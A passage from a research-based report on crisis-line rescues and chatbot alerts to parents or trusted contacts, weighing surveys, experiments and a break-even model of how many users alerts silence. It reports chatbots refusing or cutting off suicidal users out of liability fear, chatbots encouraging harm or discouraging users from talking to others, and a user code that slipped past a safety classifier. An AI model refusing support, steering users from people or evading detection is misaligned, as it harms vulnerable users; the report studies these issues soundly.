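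Whether a call leads to a rescue depends on the centre as well as the caller. Four centres supplied data on 42,242 calls in 2007, and the share of calls that led to a rescue ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 8.5% at another. The network concluded that centres differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it, though some may have received more urgent calls.

Practice has also changed. Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004, and in 33 of them an attempt was under way. Emergency services went to six of these callers. Eight callers changed their minds, and in ten cases the counsellor didn't begin a rescue. That finding led the Lifeline to write guidelines for callers at imminent risk, and all its centres had adopted a common policy by 2012, according to Draper, Murphy and colleagues in *Helping callers to the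 National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*. The share of attempts that prompted a rescue rose from 18% in Mishara's study to 77% in Gould's. Part of the rise may be due to a difference in method, since the first figure came from outside listeners and the second from forms filled in by the counsellors themselves.

In the network's figures for 2019 to 2023, callers agreed to about half of the rescues for which centres recorded whether they consented (16,779 with consent and 16,402 without). In another 5,578 cases, one in seven of the total, the emergency services went out but could not find the person. Counsellors don't know a caller's exact location, so they pass the phone number or internet address to the 911 emergency service, which asks the phone company where the device is. That can take 15 to 20 minutes, and sometimes hours, according to *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues,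 2024), a critical report that Trans Lifeline helped to fund.

Leigh and colleagues suspect that rescues are much more common than 988 reports. They cite a 2022 survey of American states in which crisis centres sent the police on 3.6% of calls on average, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey also covered centres outside 988, some of which may take more urgent calls, and its average gave every state equal weight, whatever its size. It is better evidence that rates vary widely than that the 2% figure is wrong. Drapeau's figures are also imperfect, because centres supplied them voluntarily, recorded calls in different ways and sometimes submitted two conflicting reports for the same month.

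### What happened to the people rescued

Gould and colleagues' forms covered what counsellors did during a call, so they don't show whether the person survived, went to hospital against their will or ever phoned a crisis line again. 988 requires its centres to confirm that the emergency services made contact, but that contact could be anything from a life-saving rescue to a frightening argument on a doorstep. Leigh and colleagues asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for records on rescues and their outcomes, and after two years got a partial reply with nothing on the subject.

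Their own evidence comes from 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. Participants described police violence, involuntary hospital stays, forced medication and assault after a crisis line sent emergency services to them. Some also reported lasting effects, such as stronger suicidal thoughts, lost jobs and conflict with their families. One participant didn't know the hotline had sent emergency services until they heard sirens during the call.

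Such accounts show that rescues can do serious harm, but not how often they do. As in Fox and colleagues' survey, people with a grievance were more likely to take part. Someone whose life a rescue saved might be grateful, ashamed or uninterested in answering questions about hotlines. Childline tells children to expect similarly mixed reactions, and that they might feel angry, worried or even relieved.

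Counsellors' records cover several hundred urgent calls but stop when the call ends. The interviews describe what happened afterward to a few people, who weren't chosen to be typical. Estimating the average benefit of a rescue would require records and interviews that cover the same callers.

### Who avoids calling, and why

In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau reports, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police if they called, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. These worries were about a hypothetical call, and some of the worried people would no doubt call anyway. The poll also came only nine months after 988 opened, when few people had any experience of it.

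Leigh and colleagues asked more directly whether people would hold back. Among 86 participants who had used a crisis hotline, 54 (63%) said they would not be comfortable saying how suicidal or distressed they were if the hotline could track their location, 24 said they would be comfortable, and eight were unsure. Of all 210 participants, 75 said they were unlikely to use a hotline in future. Asked why, 66 of those 75 cited not wanting to deal with emergency responders and 46 cited location tracking.

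The 63% is at least twice the 10% to 30% fall in disclosure that seemed a fair guess for adults in the earlier experiments, and it is probably too high for callers in general. Participants were imagining a future call, and people who feel uncomfortable may still confide. Half of those surveyed were trans, and almost three quarters had a disability that was not physical, so the sample may include many people with experience of psychiatric care. Among participants who had used a hotline, 41 of the 54 who were trans (76%) would be uncomfortable, compared with 13 of the other 32 (41%). A sample drawn by a less interested party might give a lower figure still.

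Interview participants described several ways of holding back on calls. One always began by denying being a danger to anyone, even when actively suicidal, so that the operator wouldn't send the police, but then had to seem distressed enough that the operator wouldn't hang up. Another used to hang up when asked about location, especially as an adolescent, and a third called from a number that could hide the caller's identity. All three still used crisis lines, but the counsellors may have underestimated the danger they were in. This kind of suppression is hard to detect, and it undermines the assessment that is supposed to trigger a rescue.

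Some people aren't afraid to call a crisis line because they don't know it might involve the police. Several of Leigh and colleagues' participants didn't know this when they called, and some still didn't when the researchers interviewed them. Leigh and colleagues criticize 988 for advertising itself as confidential without mentioning rescues. If the advertising did mention them, some people would feel better informed, but others might never call.

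Fear seems to be greatest among people whom the police or hospitals have treated badly. Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans Americans in October 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of these said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. Respondents rated their comfort with the police between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale, the lowest of five professions, but those who felt unsafe calling may have feared a prejudiced operator as much as a police visit. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report hearing from people with experience of suicidal crises that some avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold.

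In the 2015 survey, about a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a "crisis call". Only about 30% had ever called a suicide hotline, so that quarter is very unlikely to reflect only their own hotline calls. Relatives or strangers probably made some of the calls, and some may have gone to 911. The survey therefore doesn't show that most trans people who phone a hotline end up dealing with police.

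It is hard to tell from American call totals whether people avoid crisis lines because they fear an unwanted rescue. The 988 number received more than 10 million calls, texts and chats in its first two years, while critics were warning people about police visits and the network rewrote its policy. But the number was new and easy to remember, a national campaign advertised it, and the government put nearly 1.5 billion dollars into it. Demand could have risen even while some people stayed away out of fear, just as the totals for HIV testing hid avoidance of this kind.

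Better evidence would come from comparing the share of callers who admit to suicidal thoughts before and after a widely reported police visit or a change in what callers hear when they phone. Researchers could also have made this comparison over the years when American centres went from rarely sending emergency services during an attempt to usually sending them, although few callers would have known that the rules had changed.

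The administrators of 988 asked for the power to see every caller's exact location, which would have alarmed Leigh and colleagues' participants. In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, instead proposed that phone companies use the closest mobile mast to route each call to a nearby centre, without passing on the caller's exact location. Callers would get a local counsellor without giving up more of their anonymity.

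### Why the services are hard to compare

Comparing 988's results with Trans Lifeline's would not reliably show which saves more lives, because callers choose which line to phone. People who are terrified of the police are more likely to choose Trans Lifeline, which promises not to call the police. If Trans Lifeline's callers speak more freely, they may do so because of this promise or because its operators have had similar experiences. Trans Lifeline reports good results from its approach but gives no figures on what happened to callers who were in danger and refused help. An anonymous service with a rule against tracing callers would find those figures hard to collect.

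Differences between Britain and the United States complicate any comparison of Samaritans with 988. Most British police officers don't carry guns, and British hospitals don't bill patients for a night's stay. Some of what American callers fear wouldn't happen in Britain, so the same policy on sending help without consent could deter fewer people there. Comparing the two countries' suicide rates would be even less useful, because the difference in access to guns alone could hide any effect of a helpline's rules.

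Nobody has run a trial that randomly assigned callers to a line that rescues without consent or one that doesn't. Few ethics committees would allow it, since some callers would be in the middle of an attempt. Researchers could more easily randomise whether the greeting includes a plain statement of when the line sends help, which would test the effect of a warning without changing the response to emergencies.

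988 and Trans Lifeline have opposing policies, but both can be right in their reasoning. 988's argument is about the person already on the line, who may be glad next week to have survived. Trans Lifeline's is mostly about people who, fearing a rescue they didn't agree to, would not call or would lie if they did. The balance can differ between groups. If trans callers are more likely to be silenced by a rescue policy and more likely to be hurt by the rescue itself, both sides of the earlier inequality count against active rescue for them. The policy could still be right for an older man who has no history of trouble with the police and may never have thought about the policy.

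### What carries over to chatbots

The most useful lesson from crisis lines is that a trained listener can do a lot before anyone else is told. Counsellors keep talking to callers while deciding whether to send help, and can ask whether they have already done something to harm themselves or whether anyone else is in the house. OpenAI's reviewers only read the conversation and can't ask questions. The notice that ChatGPT shows adults before a review is a small step towards negotiation, but users can't explain their situation to the reviewer who will decide, and the reviewer can't find out that the danger has passed unless the user happens to write that it has.

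The alerts to parents depart further from crisis-line practice. Childline tries to discuss the decision with the child beforehand, and it contacts professionals rather than parents. OpenAI and Meta alert parents and describe no such discussion. Childline has counsellors who can work with social services, while a company in California may have no adult to contact except the one who linked the accounts. But a service can promise never to tell parents and still send an ambulance, and that promise removes the worry that teenagers in Fox and colleagues' study chose most often.

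A chatbot company usually holds a user's email address and perhaps a phone number or payment details, so its users can't stay anonymous as easily as Samaritans' callers, who can withhold their names. It may also hold months of conversations, far more than a counsellor learns in one call. Yet it may know little about the user's situation that evening, including whether they are alone or whether the account belongs to them. It may not know where the user is, either. American emergency services failed to find the caller in one in seven dispatches, even though many of those callers had just been speaking to a counsellor, and Meta's planned referrals to emergency services may run into the same difficulty. A friend or relative usually knows where the user lives, which is one practical argument for alerting a contact before the police.

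988's case for acting without consent rests partly on the idea that someone who phones a suicide prevention line has arguably asked to be stopped. That argument is much weaker for someone who opens a general chatbot, perhaps to get help with an email, and ends up writing about wanting to die. Enrolling a trusted contact is better evidence of what the user would want. It resembles a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document that records a person's treatment wishes before a crisis. 988's review form includes a question about whether the counsellor looked for one. But a directive can cover much more than a trusted contact, including whom not to call.

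Chatbot users may also fear a rescue more than callers do. Ajmani and colleagues' participants did not call the helplines that their chatbots suggested. If some people use chatbots because they are afraid of what a crisis line would do, alerts could put off a larger share of chatbot users than one would expect from the studies of callers. The same fear would also weaken the alternative to alerts that most American laws have chosen. An operator can comply with New York's law by referring a suicidal user to 988, which the user may have come to the chatbot to avoid.

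## What chatbot users say about being escalated

Researchers have seldom asked chatbot users directly about alerts. The closest evidence comes from a survey on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal person, another on privacy settings, and a few experiments that changed what a chatbot promised its users. Most of it measures preferences, and none of it shows how people react when a company messages a friend or parent about them.

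### How a chatbot should respond to a suicidal person

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support in the past year and had a recent mental health problem, which could be anything from symptoms of a diagnosed condition to thoughts of killing themselves. About half (51.5%) had thought about suicide in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Because the participants were all adults, with an average age of 38, the results are a poor guide to the teenagers whose parents get alerts.

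Participants imagined a user who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide and partly want to go through with it. They then ranked six possible responses from most to least appropriate.

| Possible response | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources at once, before the conversation goes on | Resource or handoff |
| Acknowledge the user, then show the same resources | Resource or handoff |
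| Connect the user to a human at once | Resource or handoff |
| Ask a few questions about safety and circumstances, then offer help that fits the answers | Engagement |
| Ask what help the user wants, and keep talking while offering options | Engagement |
| Keep talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear | Engagement |

Acknowledging the user and then showing crisis resources ranked highest, ahead of showing the resources immediately. 44 people (21.8%) ranked connecting the user to a human first, and 50 (24.8%) ranked it last. That difference is well within chance, but both shares are above the roughly 17% expected if everyone had ranked the responses at random, so the idea attracted strong feelings both ways.

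Varadarajan and colleagues also gave each person a score: the average rank of the three engagement responses minus the average rank of the other three. Scores can run from −3 to +3, and because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means the person preferred resources or a handoff. The average was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with ideation, and +0.07 among those with two or more risk markers.

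The users at highest risk, for whom companies built alerts, were therefore the least keen on resources and handoffs, which fits the worry that alerts would put them off. But they did not reject resources and handoffs, since their score of +0.07 means that, on average, they ranked the two kinds of response about equally.

The score also combines showing a helpline number with handing the user over to a person. Suppose one participant ranks the two helpline responses first and second and the human last. The average rank of those three responses is 3, the average rank of the other three is 4, and the score is +1. A second participant who ranks the human first, acknowledgement with resources second, and immediate resources last also scores +1, although the two disagree completely about involving a human.

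People at risk may therefore have given lower scores because they were tired of helpline numbers. Before the survey, the researchers analysed Reddit posts, which they paraphrased to protect the writers. One poster complained that a standard crisis message would make no difference in an emergency because they already knew its contents. People who have been suicidal have probably seen that message more often than others, and may rank it lower without being more afraid of a handoff.

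None of the six responses was an alert to a third party. A user whom a chatbot connects to a human takes part in the conversation, and the human could be a trained counsellor the user doesn't know. An alert goes to somebody who knows the user, and the user may not be there when that person reads it. Participants' rankings of the human may therefore not predict how they would feel about an alert, which could also depend on whether it went to their mother or to a friend they had chosen. Participants also judged what would be appropriate for an imaginary user, and did not say whether they themselves would stop confiding in a chatbot that responded that way.

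### Wanting a crisis noticed and wanting privacy

Other answers in the survey show why a user might want help and still fear an alert. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of a chatbot noticing when they are in a crisis at 4.16 on average. They rated openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34, second only to honesty about what the chatbot doesn't know. Most people seem to want both, so a company that sends alerts without explaining the limits of privacy would give them only the first.

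About a fifth of participants (21.3%) said they had used AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody could look after him if the participant were hospitalized. But only 5.9% named distrust or fear of the health system as their main reason, while 17.8% named not wanting to burden or worry anyone. If these answers are accurate, a promise never to call the emergency services would address a fear that many users have but few put first. More users were mainly concerned about burdening or worrying someone, which an alert to a friend could do.

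Some users would welcome help from a person. Another Reddit poster asked whether setting off all of a chatbot's safety protocols would bring any human help, and whether they could reach someone by phone without going that far. Alerts could lead a user like this to write more openly, as three of Knorr and Ammerman's participants did when they knew that a research team would check on them.

Before ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact, it encourages the user to get in touch with that person. In the survey, participants whose chatbots had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of saying they had contacted someone they trusted (plausible range 1.3 to 3.5). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting either a professional or a trusted person. People who are already inclined to call a friend may steer the conversation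 that way, so the link doesn't prove that the suggestion works. If it does work, it might provide some of the benefit of an alert without one being sent.

### Privacy from the people closest to the user

The privacy survey by Kwesi and colleagues included no control over alerts, but its 354 participants explained their ratings in writing, and many described people they did not want reading their chats. They worried about snooping spouses, friends who pick up their phone, and relatives who know its password. One wrote that being able to delete an account and its data would remove any fear of their words reaching "the public or my loved ones". An alert would reach the people these users were hiding from. Another participant wrote that being too honest about mental health could bring the police to the door.

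Participants also rated a control over who can see a conversation less favourably than deletion, with 0.42 times the odds of a more favourable rating. This compares the control with deletion rather than with having no control, so it doesn't prove that the sharing control put people off. The written answers suggest that it did put some off. Thirty-five participants feared exposing themselves by accident, through a wrong click or a fault, and one would have preferred a chatbot that couldn't share anything.

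Trusted Contact could have a similar effect even on ChatGPT users who leave it off, because anyone who reads about it learns that staff may review a conversation and that someone outside the company can be alerted. Participants reacted in much the same way to a switch that stops a company from training its AI on their conversations. The switch made many of them consider for the first time that their conversations might be used for training, and they felt less protected with it than with any other control.

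About a third of the participants (116) wrote that privacy controls would let them be more honest, and a similar number (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised. Forty expressed both views. Another 59 thought that no control offered real protection. Introducing alerts may not make people in this last group much less open, because they already assume that others can read what they write, but it could have a larger effect on people who trust the controls.

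### What changes when a chatbot promises to forget

In the best available experiment, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) asked 127 Americans to talk to a chatbot on two days. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would remember everything and get to know them. It asked about hobbies on one day and about loneliness and painful losses on the other, in random order.

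When asked about loneliness, people who talked to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing than those who talked to the companion, averaging 5.98 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.54. The gap was wider when loneliness was the first day's topic, at 5.92 to 5.20. When people discussed hobbies first and loneliness a day later, there was no reliable difference, and several said the easier conversation had helped them open up.

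Comfort changed more than disclosure did. Both groups rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7, with no significant difference. Participants' answers about loneliness averaged 86 words with the stranger and 73 with the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. The honesty ratings may have missed some holding back, since a vague answer can still be honest. One person who talked to the companion kept some answers vague, and another left out names and anything identifiable.

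The researchers logged every message in both groups to fix faults and count words, although they did not read what people wrote. The chatbot's promise to forget was therefore not quite true, and the extra comfort came from believing it. A promise of secrecy can likewise make chatbot users more comfortable whether or not the company keeps it. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, participants who reported that a chatbot had promised them confidentiality relied on AI more than those who did not.

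A chatbot that remembers a user's loneliness is much less threatening than one that tells a parent the user may be suicidal, so the study probably understates how much a warning about alerts would reduce comfort. But a person in a crisis may also need the conversation more than a paid volunteer does, and so keep talking despite the warning. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 chatbot users that point that way. Most participants did not think that a chatbot could really care about them, but its understanding and helpfulness still led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show how strong this effect is or whether it would persist after a warning.

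In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had 188 people answer a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit the transcript afterwards. The other two knew in advance that they could, and one of these also got suggestions from an AI about which personal details to remove. All three groups were about equally confident in disclosing and gave answers of similar quality. The AI's suggestions led people to remove more identifying details, while some of those who edited without suggestions added new ones.

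Being able to retract what they said didn't lead people in that study to disclose noticeably more, but what people say in a job interview is less sensitive than a wish to die. Participants also couldn't fully retract their words, because the researchers kept the unedited transcripts. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who calls a message a joke after seeing OpenAI's notice can't fully take it back, because the systems that triggered the notice have already processed it.

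### The argument that chatbots abandon people in crisis

Other critics argue that chatbots already push suicidal users away by refusing to talk to them. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. According to the paper, some companies design their chatbots to engage as little as possible once a user seems to be in danger, because they fear lawsuits. Such a chatbot answers a question about feeling sad but responds to a riskier one with a refusal or a standard helpline message. The user may have no one else to turn to, be unable to afford care, or have had a bad experience with the service the chatbot recommends. A teenager opening up for the first time may feel rejected and not try again.

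The paper proposes treating the chatbot like a *community helper*, an ordinary person such as a teacher or religious leader who has learned to spot the signs of a crisis, listen, and connect people to help. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking before and during a referral, and work out a next step the user could accept, for instance by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. In some cases it would still recommend emergency care even if the user objected. The paper covers adults and older adolescents, and accepts tighter limits for younger children.

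Seven of the 14 authors work for Microsoft or did so while preparing the paper, and Microsoft Research supported it. Microsoft makes the chatbot Copilot and would benefit from the paper's proposal that governments consider protecting developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention and so has an interest in the community-helper model. The paper discloses all these ties, and they don't make its argument wrong. But it reports no new data, and testing its central claim, that a cold referral discourages people from seeking help later, would require a study that follows people after the referral.

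Saltz and Leibowicz similarly suggest that a chatbot may do harm if it cuts off a conversation and so abandons someone in crisis. They wrote this in a primer for a workshop held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. They also describe the *warm handoff*, in which a care provider personally connects a patient to the next provider. One study found that this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Workshop participants, who met at OpenAI's offices in March 2026, thought the problem of making a warm handoff from a chatbot to a person was largely unsolved.

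These arguments count only partly against alerts, because the user could go on talking to the chatbot while a reviewer reads the chat. Neither work argues that companies should never tell anyone. Kaveladze and colleagues do not discuss messages to relatives, and Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether an AI system should breach confidentiality as clinicians sometimes must. But the arguments do apply to a user who leaves after learning that someone else may be told about the conversation. That user loses the chance to talk, just as if the chatbot had refused.

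### What chatbots do when a user refuses help

Chatbots now seem to err more often by recommending outside help too readily than by failing to recommend it, at least when users talk about their feelings rather than ask for dangerous information. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used a script to play a suicidal user in 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in their first reply. The scripted user then refused for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times.

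The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help to users who refused it. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first one (an average of 0.01). Eight chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. Most chatbots offered to keep talking in the great majority of their replies, so few abandoned the user in the way Kaveladze and colleagues describe.

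The four Claude models rarely repeated their recommendation to seek help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Community helpers learn to avoid that role because their task is to connect the person to others.

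Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way of getting it. This matters for alerts because when a user refuses a referral, the company has to decide whether to tell someone itself. A user who fears hospital, or who has nobody to look after a sick husband, could explain this if the chatbot asked. The chatbot might then find a step the user would accept, and a reviewer who later read the conversation would know that a message to the family might make matters worse.

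The scripted user always refused in the same words, but a real user might hesitate or give a reason. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their consumer apps, so ChatGPT and the Gemini app may behave differently from the models they tested.

### The case for telling someone

Parents tend to favour alerts for their own children. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports the views of parents and experts. One participant said the company should "100%" make contact if their child wrote a suicidal message. The experts accepted that parents should be told about explicit talk of suicide or self-harm, but not about ordinary sadness or loneliness. They worried that constant oversight would destroy the openness that might make a chatbot useful. So even supporters of alerts accept that monitoring children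 can stop them confiding, and they disagree with critics mainly about whether a serious danger justifies that risk.

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed users and interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people, which a chatbot can't supply, essential in a crisis. This supports helping users reach someone, but it doesn't settle whether the user or the chatbot should make the first contact. The paper recommends that chatbots prepare users to take a step towards other people, whereas an alert takes that step for them.

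Families who have lost someone, such as Sophie Rottenberg's parents, can say that nobody gave them the chance to respond, and they can see what an alert might have changed. If a child kept confiding in a chatbot because it told nobody, and the family never learned of the danger, the family can't testify that the lack of an alert helped.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the conversation itself is safe. Participants with past-year suicidal ideation reported the same benefits from AI as the others but more harm. Of all participants, 54% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 67% among those with active suicidal thoughts and 44% among those without. Participants answered from memory and the researchers did not see the conversations,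 so some reports may be mistaken. People in greater distress may also remember their chats more negatively.

However, 75% of all participants found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. Of the 107 who considered it very important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said that AI helped with this often or almost every time. If those reports are right, many users would be worse off without the chatbot, and the 16% who said AI was their only source of support would lose the most. In that group, 70% had had suicidal ideation in the past year. These users are the most exposed to a bad chatbot, an outsider's help might matter most to them, and they probably have the fewest people to name as a contact.

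### The missing experiment and the companies' own figures

No published experiment seems to have tested how chatbot users respond to a warning about alerts. The memory experiment comes closest, but it isn't a close match. OpenAI and Meta also don't seem to have published figures on how many users wrote about suicide before and after their alerts began.

OpenAI has released some of the data such a comparison would need. Ajmani and colleagues report that in October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of active users, about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent each week. The estimate came out a month after alerts to parents started and seven months before Trusted Contact, so it could serve as a baseline for adults. The comparison would also need a second figure, counted in the same way with the same detection system, and separate totals for teenagers.

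OpenAI has enough users that it could detect a very small effect by showing a plain explanation of alerts to a random half of them. Each half would contain about 600,000 people a week who would otherwise write about suicide. If the explanation stopped 1% of them from doing so, 6,000 fewer people in the informed half would write about it, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1,100. One week would be enough to see whether disclosure had fallen, but not whether the people who stayed silent had told somebody else.

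Meta could learn something without a new experiment, because it started its alerts to parents in only four countries. It could compare how the share of teenagers writing about self-harm changed in those countries with how it changed elsewhere over the same months. Edwards used this method to study American state laws. A news story or a difference in school holidays could distort the result, but the comparison would at least measure what teenagers did.

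Researchers outside the companies can't do this work without the data. Saltz and Leibowicz write that legal worries and competition limit what AI companies share about suicide prevention. Participants at their workshop proposed that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers, so that companies would not be the only ones with evidence that might embarrass them. Such an archive would raise a problem, because users who learned that researchers might read their conversations would have to consider those readers too before they wrote.

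## At what level of risk others should be told

Without figures from the companies, nobody can say how many users stop confiding in chatbots because of alerts. But we can still work out how many would have to stop before the alerts did more harm than good. That number depends partly on the level of risk that triggers an alert. A company that lowers this threshold tells others about more people in danger, but it also sends more false alerts and probably makes more users hold back.

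### The break-even point

The earlier inequality averaged useful and useless alerts together. Separating them shows what false alerts cost. Take everyone who would disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that sent no alerts, and let

- *v* be what the conversation is worth to each of them, over and above whatever they would do without it
- *r* be the share about whom the company rightly tells someone
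- *b* be the added benefit of each of those escalations
- *a* be the number of false alerts for each person in the group
- *h* be the harm that each false alert does
- *s* be the share whom the alerts silence.

Without alerts, each person gets *v*. With alerts, only 1 − *s* of them still confide. Each of these gets *v* plus an average of *r* × *b*, and the harm of the false alerts comes off the total:

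(1 − *s*) × (*v* + *r* × *b*) − *a* × *h*.

The alerts break even when this equals *v*. Solving for *s* gives

break-even *s* = (*r* × *b* − *a* × *h*) / (*v* + *r* × *b*).

Suppose, with invented values, that a conversation is worth 1, a useful alert is worth 10 and a false alert does harm of 1. Suppose also that the company rightly sends alerts about 5% of people and sends one false alert for every ten people. Among 1,000 people, the conversations are worth 1,000, the 50 useful alerts add 500 and the 100 false alerts subtract 100. If everyone keeps confiding, alerts leave the group 400 better off. If the number of false alerts stays the same, each person who stops confiding reduces that gain by 1.5, which is 1 for the lost conversation and 0.5 for an average share of the useful alerts' benefit. The gain disappears once about 267 people, or 27%, stop confiding.

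The experiments on disclosure suggested that 10% to 30% of adults might hold back. With these invented values, alerts would do good overall if 10% held back and slight harm if 30% did.

One way to check whether 10 is a reasonable value for *b* is to estimate how many suicide attempts an alert prevents. If one in 20 of the people rightly escalated would otherwise have attempted suicide, and an alert prevents one in ten of those attempts, then each alert prevents 1/200 of an attempt on average. For an alert to be worth ten conversations, each conversation must prevent about 1/2,000 of an attempt, or do as much good in other ways. Someone who thinks that talking to the chatbot at 3 a.m. protects people better than this would use a smaller *b*. Lowering *b* to 5 reduces the break-even share from 27% to 12%.

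The harm of a false alert matters as much. If each one does 5 units of harm instead of 1, perhaps because it starts a serious argument at home, the break-even share is zero, so the alerts do no good overall even if no user stops confiding in the chatbot.

The formula assumes that silence doesn't reduce the number of false alerts, because many of them concern people with nothing to hide, such as someone writing a story. Like the earlier inequality, it also assumes that people in serious danger fall silent at the same rate as everyone else. If a random 100 of the 1,000 people fall silent, the alerts still do much more good than harm. But if those 100 include 30 of the 50 people whom alerts would have helped, the alerts no longer do more good than harm.

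### If the conversation is worth little or does harm

If the conversation is worth nothing to users, *v* is zero and the break-even share rises to 80%. It stays below 100% because the company would keep sending false alerts as the number of useful ones fell.

If the chatbot makes suicidal people worse, *v* is negative. In the invented example, once *v* falls below −0.1, alerts do more good than harm no matter how many people stop confiding in the chatbot, because keeping people away from it protects them. This is a poor argument for alerts, because the benefit comes from scaring users away rather than getting them help. A company with such a chatbot should repair it or stop it from discussing suicide.

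Silenced users may also turn to people. If a quarter of them do, and each gains as much as each of the others loses, *v* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the break-even share rises to 40%. If half do, the break-even share is 80% again. The therapy studies suggest that many silenced users would tell nobody new, so a quarter is easier to believe than half. Those who favour alerts therefore need evidence about how many users would be silenced and how many of those would turn to people.

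### How many flags are wrong

The values of *r* and *a* depend on how well a company can tell who is in danger. Companies usually start with an automated system that flags conversations for staff to read. A wrong flag leads to a false alert only if staff act on it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially, but NPR still used them almost a year later in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

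The number rounds to one million people in 800 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the system flags 90% of that million and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| Users in one week | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of suicidal planning | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Not showing them | 799,000,000 | 799,000 |
| All | 800,000,000 | 1,699,000 |

About 47% of the flags are wrong, even though the system wrongly flags only about one in 1,000 of the users who show no signs of planning. This is because there are so many of those users. With OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users who show signs of planning, instead of one million, 43% of the flags are wrong. With one million, 90% are wrong if the system wrongly flags 1% of the other users, and 8% are wrong if it wrongly flags 0.01%. For nine in ten flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 of the other users each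 week.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some wrong flags to find a useful share of the people at risk. Wrong flags also add up. If they fell at random, a weekly rate of 0.1% would mean that about one in 20 users without suicidal plans would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as novelists, nurses and those who joke about dying.

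Human review, which both OpenAI and Meta promise before any alert, can remove many wrong flags. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the wrong flags and confirmed 90% of the right ones, about 9% of alerts would be false. But review takes time. If 1% of users had a trusted contact and each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 35 full-time reviewers. If it lowered the threshold until the system wrongly flagged 1% of users, it would need about 185. A company that promises a decision within an hour therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to keep wrong flags rare.

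Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested an AI system that detects suicidal thoughts and self-injury in real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work for the company. Clinicians who didn't know the system's decisions read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The system had flagged all six, but also five of the other 594, so 45% of its flags were wrong. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere between 54% and 100%. If a system with the same error rate screened ChatGPT's users once a week, about 87% of its flags would be wrong, because signs of suicidal planning are much rarer there.

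The study also found that, in a larger sample of 20,000 conversations, the classifier Ash uses as a separate safety check missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of these. A company that relied on such a classifier to send alerts would have told nobody about any of the 80. One user had agreed with the chatbot on a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and how strong they were, and the classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code. Someone could use a code like this deliberately to avoid an alert.

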